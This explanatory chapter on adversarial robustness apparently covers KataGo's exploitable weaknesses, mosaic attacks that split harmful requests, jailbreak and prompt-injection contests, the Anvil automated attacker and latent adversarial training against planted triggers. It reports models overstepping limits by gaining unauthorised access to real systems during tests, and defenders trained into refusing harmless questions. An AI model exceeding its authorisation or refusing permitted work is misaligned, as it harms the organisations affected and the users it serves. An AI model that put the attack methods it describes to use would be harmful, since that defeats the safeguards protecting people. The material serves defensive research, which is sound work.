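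Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search ranked highest and which player won. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from.

Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. A billion games of 300 moves each would cover at most 300 billion of them, so the network has to generalise from a tiny sample. KataGo's own play determines what is in that sample. Suppose the network wrongly evaluates a certain shape of group as safe. It then won't attack the shape as white or defend it as black, so the mistake rarely decides a game and training does little to correct it.

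### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, to exploit mistakes like this. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it could run KataGo's network to predict the reply, but it could not see the network's parameters. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program, so training started with early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

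Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary claimed one corner and scattered a few stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing without search, then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The scattered stones stopped most of KataGo's territory from counting under the computer rules, so KataGo lost. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way.

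KataGo had trained under these rules, although its losses look like a technicality. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of a sample of 250 games. The adversary's network, which had trained on many such games, predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged them because they were so unlike the positions in its self-play.

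The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against this patched version, and it learned a different strategy. The second adversary also beat the unpatched program, even when KataGo searched deeply.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
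| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than any human, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. More search helps. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move with 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it didn't find the right move even with a billion.

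The adversary isn't good at Go. After more than 2,300 public games on an online server, it had a novice's ranking. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger, which would have made self-play more trustworthy at high levels of skill.

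### How far was KataGo from equilibrium?

Go is one of the games in which idealised self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium. At equilibrium, no opponent could win more than half its games against KataGo, provided each side played black equally often. If $w(\pi',\pi)$ is the share of games that opponent $\pi'$ wins against program $\pi$, the most that any opponent can gain above an even score is

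$$E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'} w(\pi',\pi)-\tfrac12\;\ge\; w(\pi_{\text{adv}},\pi)-\tfrac12$$

This quantity is called exploitability, and any adversary $\pi_{\text{adv}}$ gives a lower bound on it. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo means that its exploitability is at least 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5. By this measure, KataGo was almost as far from equilibrium as possible, even though it beats every human.

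The evidence from Go doesn't contradict Theorem 1 on safe defenders, which describes what happens at equilibrium. But it makes it much harder to accept that self-play will reach equilibrium for language models, because Go meets the conditions of the convergence proofs far better than any safety-training game does.

### The weakness, and a human who used it

The second adversary exploits groups that form a loop. It first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's stones form a ring, which the adversary slowly encircles from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, the adversary placed this bait on move 20 and began the encirclement on move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move until move 189. In games against this adversary, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until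 shortly before the capture, often until one move before it.

The expert said beginners would have seen the danger. KataGo probably had too little practice with these shapes. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Go has been un-solved* estimated that they had appeared in far less than a few tenths of a percent of self-play games, too few for the network to learn a general rule. KataGo's developer recalled in an online thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, that the weakness was first noticed around 2020 or 2021 and that other Go programs shared it. KataGo continued to train against itself and still had the weakness in 2022.

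Kellin Pelrine, the expert on the team, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would almost never let a human professional lose. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* quotes him saying the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. The project's *Human games* page also lists six wins in nine games against Leela Zero, another program, which the adversary had never trained against.

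These results matter for security because Pelrine had no access to the bot's network. Someone can develop an attack on a program they can run themselves, then use it against one they can't inspect.

### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its self-play training so that about one in 1,250 games started from positions where the loop attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops.

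Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this up by testing three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained new adversaries against later KataGo networks, which had practised on loop positions for a year or more. They also ran nine rounds of their own adversarial training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving against that adversary. The adversary then trained against the improved defender.

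The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might explain why KataGo had trouble with large loops. So Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

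New adversaries beat all three. The last column of the table gives the computing power used to train each adversary as a share of that used to train the defender. The adversary's figure includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defence | New adversary | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on loops, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
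| Practice on loops, December 2023 | Loop attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice on loops, May 2024 | Loop attack with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained loop attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Loop attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The adversary used more computing power than the transformer because the transformer had trained only briefly. Most of the adversary's computing power had gone into training the original version, which won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without any further training. Since the transformer was vulnerable too, the convolutional design is unlikely to be the root cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely one, because a system has little reason to explore when its opponent chooses moves exactly as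 it does.

Architecture may still affect how severe the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs cut the cyclic adversary's average success from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the test appears to have used the existing adversary, and the other defences had also done well against attacks that predated them.

### What the defenders learned

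The retrained defenders resisted old attacks quite well. After KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new adversaries to its training, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to zero, and one loop attack's fell from 65% to 3%. The defender from the arms race could beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, so it wasn't forgetting how to beat old attacks as it learned to beat new ones.

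The program didn't learn a general defence against loops. The adversary's later attacks varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, but these differences hardly matter to a human player. An amateur can defend against all of the attacks in the same way, by capturing the stones inside the ring first. Yet each variation was new enough to beat a superhuman program that had already trained on several others. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary for general readers, KataGo's developer pointed out that the separately trained attack and the one on the transformer were still attacks on loops.

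In the gift attack, by contrast, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from taking back a stone in return. The developer checked older networks and found that they misjudged these positions too, so the weakness had probably been there all along, like most of those that Ziegler and colleagues found in their injury classifier.

The arms race made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at higher visit counts. Wang and colleagues had thought that much more adversarial training could plausibly make KataGo impractical to exploit, and this result gives that idea some support. The main obstacle is the computing power needed to find attacks, which was 18 times that needed to train against them. The defender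 also got worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues hoped that training with populations of opponents might do better. *Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments on another two-player game that are consistent with this. Two population methods generally produced players that were harder to exploit than a player trained alone, but an opponent trained from scratch against each finished player still learned to beat it more than half the time.

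*When Actions Disappear* (2026) found that self-play agents in simplified poker and other small games were also brittle when an adversary chose which of their legal moves to remove. As the poker games grew from 50 to 5,531 states, the adversary went from 2.2 to 4.8 times as effective as removing moves at random. A normal opponent can't remove moves, so this is little evidence about gaps in what the agents practised. But it is further evidence that self-play doesn't prepare an agent for an opponent with unfamiliar powers.

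### How well does Go stand in for language models?

KataGo's original training is a poor match for GPT-Red's, because KataGo played against copies of itself that were trying to play good Go, whereas GPT-Red was rewarded for making other models fail. The nine-round arms race is a closer comparison, because its attacker was also trained only to beat the defender. Its result is therefore more worrying for the case for self-play, even though its numbers are less dramatic. Its rounds were long, though, and each defender faced one frozen adversary at a time. An attacker that kept learning alongside several defenders might have covered more kinds of loop, and Wallace and colleagues did get their most robust defenders from attackers that learned during training.

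In most other respects, a language model's task looks harder than a Go program's. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from on each turn, while a message can contain almost anything. Go also has a perfect judge, so every capture of a loop counted against KataGo, whereas a language model's judge may miss the harm. Defending against strange attacks is part of playing Go well, so in principle a Go program gives up nothing by becoming robust, but a language model that becomes more suspicious may refuse harmless requests.

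Self-play may also stall more easily outside board games. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) considers a game in which one model sets tasks for another to solve. It argues that enough self-play should explore Go and chess well enough to reach superhuman strength, but that a sufficiently intelligent task-setter can find strategies that earn high rewards while the solver learns nothing useful. The claim about Go is compatible with KataGo's failures, because a program can reach superhuman strength without exploring every kind of position. KataGo never had the problem with task-setters, because both sides in Go play to win.

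A language model does have one big advantage over a Go program, because it can refuse, as the proof of Theorem 1 requires. If it suspects a trick, it can refuse without working out how the trick operates. A Go program that suspects a group is in danger still has to find the one or two moves that save it, and resigning counts as a loss.

But a model has to notice the danger before it can refuse, and KataGo was almost certain it was winning. If the rules had let it call off any game for half a point, it would often have realised its mistake just in time to do so, one move before the capture. A chatbot usually has to decide whether to refuse before it writes the harmful answer, and an agent can't unsend an email. A separate filter that checks answers before the user sees them gives the developer a similar second chance, provided the filter doesn't share the model's blind spot.

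Language models also start with far more relevant knowledge than KataGo did. KataGo had never seen a human game, so it could learn about loops only from self-play. A language model has read many descriptions of fraud, forged authority and manipulation before its first round of safety training, and may recognise a trick that its attacker never tried. This is a good reason to expect fewer gaps that any beginner could spot. This knowledge helps less with attacks that exploit how a model processes text, such as GPT-Red's fake chains of thought, because people had little reason to write about such attacks before language models existed.

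In the Go experiments, the adversary also trained against a frozen opponent and could play as many practice games as its computing resources allowed. A company that runs its own model can watch for repeated attempts, block the account and update the model while the attacker is still learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest similar defences for Go. These defences would help less if the model's parameters were public, since an attacker could practise on a private copy for as long as they liked.

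## Failures outside the rules of the game, and who finds them

KataGo's adversaries had to play legal moves, so KataGo could in principle have encountered every losing position during training. People who attack a language model don't have to follow the rules of its training game. The game's designers decide which text the attacker may change, how many messages an exchange lasts and what counts as harm. A defender can learn to resist every attack these rules allow and still have no training against failures the rules leave out.

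### A harmful task in harmless pieces

In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study what they call mosaic attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into several requests. Each request looks harmless and would be fine to answer on its own, but together the answers are harmful. Other multi-turn attacks start innocently and escalate, but the last message of a mosaic attack may look no more suspicious than the first.

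In their notation, the attacker has an objective $\omega$ that the defender can't see. $\text{LocalBad}_\omega(x_t,y_t)$ is 1 if the prompt and reply at turn $t$ are harmful by themselves, and $\text{Fail}_\omega(\tau)$ is 1 if the whole conversation $\tau$ is. A mosaic is a conversation in which

$$\text{LocalBad}_\omega(x_t,y_t)=0\ \text{ for every } t,\qquad\text{but}\qquad \text{Fail}_\omega(\tau)=1$$

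Self-RedTeam can't represent this, because each round is one prompt and one reply. Its rewards would even push training in the wrong direction, since they penalise an attacker whose harmful request WildGuard classifies as harmless and favour a defender that answers it.

### Why a short memory isn't enough

Suppose the same message completes a mosaic in one conversation and is an ordinary question in another. A defender that sees only the current message has to treat both alike, so let $p$ be the probability that it answers. In the malicious conversation, answering causes the harm. In the innocent one, only an answer is any use, and its value lies between some minimum $\beta>0$ and 1. Then

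$$P(\text{failure})=p,\qquad \beta p\;\le\;\text{expected helpfulness}\;\le\;p$$

The defender can remove the risk only by setting $p$ to zero, but then it is useless to the innocent user. Showing the defender the last ten messages doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can put ten irrelevant messages between the pieces. La Malfa and colleagues prove that no fixed window is enough in general.

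They propose adding a "watchman", a running record that the system updates at every turn. The record must contain enough information to determine whether answering the current message could lead to harm even if the defender refused everything afterwards. If it could, the defender refuses, and otherwise it answers. This works because, in any conversation, the defender gives its last answer only if no harm can follow when it refuses every later message, and it does refuse every later message.

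The guarantee requires that the watchman never confuse a risky history with a safe one, and that refusing everything always be harmless. Also, whenever the watchman can't tell innocent conversations apart, a single helpful answer must suit all of them.

The strongest assumption is that whenever an innocent user needs an answer, that answer is safe to give. A chemistry student and a poisoner could send the same messages in the same order, and nothing in the conversation would distinguish them. The theorem excludes such cases, which are probably common for knowledge that has both good and bad uses.

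A chatbot that rereads the whole conversation already has all the information a watchman could keep, although it may not notice the pattern. The result matters more for filters that check messages one at a time, and the same problem arises when an attacker opens a new conversation for each piece. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a monitoring service that looks for harmful patterns across requests from customers who don't let Anthropic retain their data. Earlier safeguards for these customers screened each request separately. Anthropic had already documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

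Storage is unlikely to be the main difficulty. An exact watchman may need $2^m$ states to track $m$ relevant pieces, which is over a billion for 30 pieces, but 30 bits of memory can represent them all. Recognising a completed mosaic can be much harder. If any subset of 20 stored pieces might be the dangerous one, and the watchman can only test subsets one by one, it may need about a million tests. But one test on the full set is enough if adding pieces can never make a harmful set harmless, and most real cases are probably closer to this.

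A practical watchman will make mistakes. If its worst-case chance of missing a risky history is $\delta$, the chance of failure over $N$ turns is at most $N\delta$, so a 1% miss rate allows up to a 20% risk over 20 turns. Good average performance doesn't guarantee a small $\delta$. La Malfa and colleagues point out that an attacker can aim for a history that the watchman misses, even if ordinary users almost never produce it.

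### Training on split requests

The experiments in *Reflections and Fragments* extend Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, the earlier system with a separate adapter for each role, to multi-turn conversations rather than testing a purpose-built watchman. A judge decides whether the whole conversation achieved the harmful goal and also scores the progress made at each turn, so the attacker gets credit for useful pieces.

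The table shows how often attacks succeeded on harmful tasks kept out of training.

| Model | Before training | Trained attacker, original defender | Original attacker, trained defender | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.0% | 29.0% | 7.7% | 0% → 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.0% | 74.3% | 48.5% | 0% → 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5% | 17.3% | 4.6% | 0% → 5.0% |

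Both roles improved on all three models, so a game with longer exchanges can train against these attacks. But the trained defenders in this table faced the original attacker, an easier test than the trained one. Some of the improvement may also come from general caution. On tasks from WildJailbreak, the success rate of attacks on the Qwen defender fell from 15.4% to 7.3%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. On another benchmark, the same defender failed to resist 18% of requests about drugs, up from 6% before training.

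Not every harmful task can be split this way. La Malfa and colleagues had one model divide about 40,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak and another judge whether the pieces still added up to the original. Only 38.8% passed, but that is still a large share for a type of attack that single-exchange games leave out. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic likewise argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations.

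### Games played by people

One way to find failures outside a game's rules is to invite people who didn't write those rules. TensorTrust, the online password game that later supplied one of GPT-5.6's tests, was an early example. Its clear winning condition made attacks easy to collect, but a player who got dangerous advice out of the model instead of getting past the password instruction won nothing.

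Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a prototype set of filters had withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people looking for a universal jailbreak, though it also refused many harmless requests. In February 2025, the company invited the public to a contest with eight levels, in which participants tried to elicit dangerous advice. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

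The largest published results on prompt injection come from a three-week contest in late 2025, apparently the one whose scenarios OpenAI reused to compare GPT-Red with people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of them, about 3.2%, succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the final results.

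Participants succeeded at a fairly steady rate throughout and showed no sign of running out of attacks. Some of these successes must have come from reusing methods that already worked. One participant contributed a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all telling the agent that it was inside a simulation. The group succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Each of the next three groups came from a different participant.

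The failures found in a contest can depend heavily on who enters. Adding one person who thinks differently may help more than adding a hundred who think alike, much as extra training runs add little once an attacker model has collapsed onto one strategy.

Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, with success rates from 44% to 81% depending on the model, but none of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. If so, an attacker that practises mainly on weak defenders may learn little that is useful against a strong one.

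Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest, has since repeated it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists five more rounds by August 2026, which tested for harms such as leaked private data, destroyed files and unintended payments. In October, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with $300,000 in prizes, compared with $40,000 for the 2025 contest, and tested agents more like those that companies sell.

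In Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. If people like that drop out, contests could lose ideas that security specialists wouldn't have. Fredrikson thinks a non-technical undergraduate could still become competent fairly quickly, and the new platform includes challenges for beginners.

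### Anvil: Claude as the searcher

Anthropic has also tried replacing the contestants with Claude. Its system, Anvil, runs many Claude sessions in parallel. Each sends requests to a protected model, checks which ones get through and revises its approach. Researchers can suggest starting ideas, such as using a foreign language or splitting a request over several turns. According to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anvil relies mainly on Claude's own reasoning to find an attack.

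The main test used eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of the filters that protect Claude. Anvil found a more serious jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours. In one bounty programme, people had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* notes that these are Anthropic's own results and that nobody has independently validated them.

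Anthropic sampled attacks by people and by Anvil, and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies. Both had found 30 of the strategies, only people had found 18, and only Anvil had found 6. A defender trained only on Anvil's attacks could therefore miss a third of the strategies.

Anvil was usually better than people at using the strategies that both had found. The six that only Anvil found had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people found. Many of those 18 may therefore be weak, and some may be missing from Anvil's list only because the comparison used samples. Even so, the results suggest that Anvil is better at making an attack work while people still try more kinds of attack, which is a good reason to keep using both.

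Anvil helps improve safeguards as well as break them. Anthropic used it to compare versions of a filter meant to stop models from revealing their hidden reasoning. For Opus 5.5, the number of requests Anvil needed before half its sessions succeeded rose from 2,631 to 9,003. Anthropic also checked real traffic, where the success rate of such attempts fell from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1 and from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this drop can't all be attributed to Anvil, because other protections changed during the same period. Still, this is one of very few studies to check whether progress against an in-house attacker goes along with progress against real ones, and it found that it did.

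Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, took the idea further by asking a coding agent to repair a small model whose refusals had been removed. After 12 hours, harmful answers had dropped from 470 of 663 judgments to 1. But refusals of harmless questions had risen from none to 25 of 348, beyond the five-percentage-point limit Skye and Eam had set. The agent had met that limit on the questions it practised on, but the fix didn't fully carry over to new ones.

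### What earns no prize

Contests and automated searches have rules of their own, and attacks that don't count are attacks that few people will look for.

| Search | What counted as a win | What didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 challenge | Passing all eight levels | A jailbreak that worked on only some levels |
| Late-2025 injection contest | In most scenarios, a harmful action that the agent's final response concealed | A harmful action that the response revealed |
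| Anvil's cybersecurity tests | The protected model carrying out every step of an attack | An attack in which another model wrote or ran some of the code |

The software developer Simon Willison objected to an earlier round of the Anthropic exercise, arguing that even a partial jailbreak would reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic has since acknowledged that jailbreaks vary in severity and that the industry has no agreed way to describe that severity.

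The concealment rule greatly lowers the reported figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the requirements for the final response, which gives the headline rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, about a quarter of the harmful actions met them. The rule has a good reason, since a user who can see what happened may be able to undo it. But it also excludes cases where the harm remains after the agent admits what it did, such as sending away a private file.

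In the cybersecurity tests, outside experts reported 11 successes. Anthropic rejected nine because the experts had used a second model, with weak safeguards or none, to write or run attack code. This makes sense if the aim is to measure one model's protections, but a criminal would be willing to use two. Splitting the work between them resembles a mosaic attack, in which no single model sees the whole task.

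The injection contest also fixed the attacker's goal and the one place where the malicious text could go, and gave the agent a single turn to respond, so participants were left to vary the wording. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, points out that nearly all of the 27 strategies Dziemian and colleagues identified concern how to write an injection, which is unsurprising given these rules. The contest provides much less evidence about where an attacker might plant the text or how several injections could work together.

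In other respects, the rules favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. The attackers' level of access supports that reading, but a more skilled attacker with the same access could do better, as GPT-Red did.

### Failures that need no attacker

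A model can also cause harm when nobody is trying to make it fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic responded by reviewing the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models reached the internet because of a mistake in setting up the test environment.

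In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. The models in these Claude incidents ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as the tests required. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

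Resistance to prompt injection was never meant to measure whether a model stays within its task when nobody interferes, so these incidents don't show that training for it failed. In the out-of-office example, the judge checks only for the resignation letter and the reply, so an agent that broke into a colleague's mailbox to look up the holiday dates and then wrote a perfect reply would get full marks.

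A different game could penalise this. The judge would need to check whether the agent had stayed within what the user authorised, and the attacker would need to create situations likely to lead the agent to overstep, without writing any malicious instructions. AgentSafeEvo's attacker, which builds whole tasks for an agent, could probably be adapted to do this. Monitoring is another option. The service described by Help Net Security is meant to flag both agents that exceed their users' intentions and people who misuse agents.

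## Can failures that no attacker finds be trained against or estimated?

A monitor can flag an agent only once it has started to misbehave, and contests and training games need someone to produce the input that makes it fail. Neither helps a developer before release if the trigger is something like the prime factors of RSA-2048. Researchers have instead tried training the model against a substitute for the missing input, or estimating how likely the failure is without triggering it.

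### Describing an input instead of writing it

In relaxed adversarial training, the attacker only has to describe an input on which the model would misbehave. Christiano proposed the idea, and Hubinger developed it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, calling such a description a pseudo-input. For example, an attacker can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without factoring the number.

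Nobody can run the defender on a description, so an overseer has to judge what the defender would do. For a description $\alpha$, the overseer estimates two probabilities and multiplies them:

$$\text{penalty}(\alpha)=P(\alpha\text{ occurs in use})\times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha)$$

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will ever see the factors, and a 90% chance that it would then misbehave. The penalty is 0.9%, which training is meant to reduce.

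Christiano's version restricted which descriptions the attacker could use. Without the restriction, the attacker could describe "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", and by definition no model can behave well on those. Hubinger's first factor makes the restriction less important, because such inputs should be extremely unlikely for a well-behaved model.

The second factor is much harder to estimate. The overseer can't test the model on factors that nobody has, so it has to predict what the model would do from the model's internals. Hubinger's overseer is the model itself with extra help, including people at first, so it should know about any trigger the model knows how to check for. But if the model is deceptive, its overseer may be deceptive too. Hubinger suggests using an earlier, trusted version to search back through training for the point where the bad behaviour appeared,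 then retraining from just before it.

This was a research agenda, and it depended on tools for reading a model's reasoning, which Hubinger hoped others would develop. A cruder method can attack a model's internals without understanding them.

### Disturbing the model's activations

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes some of these numbers and leaves the text alone. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, credit posts by Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for the idea of using it against failures that developers can't trigger. Their objective is

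$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the part of the network before the attack and $g_\theta$ is the part after it. This is the same min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues used for images, except that the disturbance $\delta_i$ is applied to the activations instead of the input. The bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance.

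This might help with RSA-2048. Suppose a model misbehaves only after it receives the factors. It has to record internally whether it has received them. If the record is a single activation that rises from 0 to 10, an attacker with a bound of 12 can switch it on without knowing the factors, but one with a bound of 6 may not be able to. An attacker that disturbs a layer earlier than the check has to imitate the factors themselves, which is no easier than before.

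A developer who doesn't know about the trigger can't choose the layer or the bound to suit it. Casper and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the layer, and that the size of the disturbance was hard to interpret. They settled on fairly early layers for language models and clipped the disturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch of examples. Clipping keeps the disturbances more realistic, but it could also exclude the unusual activations that a rare trigger causes.

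Their attacker simply tries to raise the loss, so it can succeed by making the model write gibberish. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version, which *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes as directing the disturbance at particular harmful behaviours. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses this objective for each prompt:

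$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|<6}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

The reply $y$ is harmless and $\tilde y$ is harmful. With the usual loss, the difference is the logarithm of how many times more likely the harmful reply is than the harmless one. One round of training goes like this:

1. The software takes a harmful prompt with one harmless and one harmful reply, and runs the prompt through the model.
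2. The attacker adds a disturbance at four places in the network: the layer that first turns words into numbers, and layers 8, 16 and 24.
3. It adjusts the disturbance 16 times, each time in the direction that makes the harmful reply more likely relative to the harmless one. If the disturbance grows beyond the bound, the software scales it back.
4. The trainer updates a small adapter four times, so that the model favours the harmless reply despite the disturbance.

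The full run has 500 rounds. The attacker uses calculus to find the direction for each adjustment, so it doesn't have to write and test thousands of messages.

### Early results

Casper and colleagues planted hidden triggers in their models, then trained them on clean data without the triggers. They tried three versions of this training, one with attacks on the input, one with attacks on the activations, and one with random disturbances. Each version trades off robustness against ordinary performance, so they ran each with many settings and compared the best trade-offs.

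On images, the latent version improved this measure by 68% more than input attacks did, both for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for small-patch triggers. For triggers that were natural features of a picture, the advantage was only 1.5%. Training on attacks that slightly altered the pixels often made the classifier more vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

The gains on text were smaller. Casper and colleagues reused Redwood Research's injury data, including the stories contractors had written to fool the classifier. Latent training improved the trade-off by only about 1% more than the alternative, both for the contractors' attacks and for planted triggers. The alternative was also weaker than a real training game, because its attacker altered the numerical representation of each word instead of writing text.

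They then gave Llama-2-7B-chat eight trigger words that each produced a nonsense reply. Latent training removed the triggers better than the alternative with one dataset and worse with the other. With some settings, all three methods, including random disturbances, strengthened the triggers. *Sleeper Agents* had found something similar for ordinary adversarial training, so moving the attack inside the model doesn't reliably prevent this.

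These experiments showed that training can sometimes weaken a trigger the trainer doesn't know about. They didn't include jailbreaks, and the largest model had only 7 billion parameters.

### A defender that refuses harmless questions

Liu and colleagues later compared Self-RedTeam with Sheshadri and colleagues' latent training on two newer models. Latent training almost eliminated harmful replies, but it also drastically affected how the models answered the harmless questions in XSTest.

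| Model | Harmless questions answered before training | After latent training | After Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.4% | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.8% | 55.2% | 96.4% |

The Llama model answered about one harmless question in 250. Its safety results are therefore very weak evidence about whether latent training can find hidden failures, since a program that always refuses would do at least as well. The Qwen result is less extreme, but that model isn't practical to use either.

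The mathematics suggests one explanation. Suppose a real input $x'$ produces activations within $\epsilon$ of those produced by a training prompt $x$. Then

$$L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x')),\,y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

If training makes the right-hand side small, the model also gives reply $y$ to $x'$, even though nobody wrote $x'$ during training. A developer wants this if $x'$ is an undiscovered jailbreak. But the inequality also holds if $x'$ is a question about how to kill a computer process and its activations lie close to those of a question about killing a person, in which case the model learns to refuse both.

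A smaller bound would include fewer harmless questions, but it would also cover fewer attacks. Attacks may not even be closer to the plain request than harmless questions are. For example, a jailbreak that wraps the request in three pages of fiction may produce activations very far from those of the plain request.

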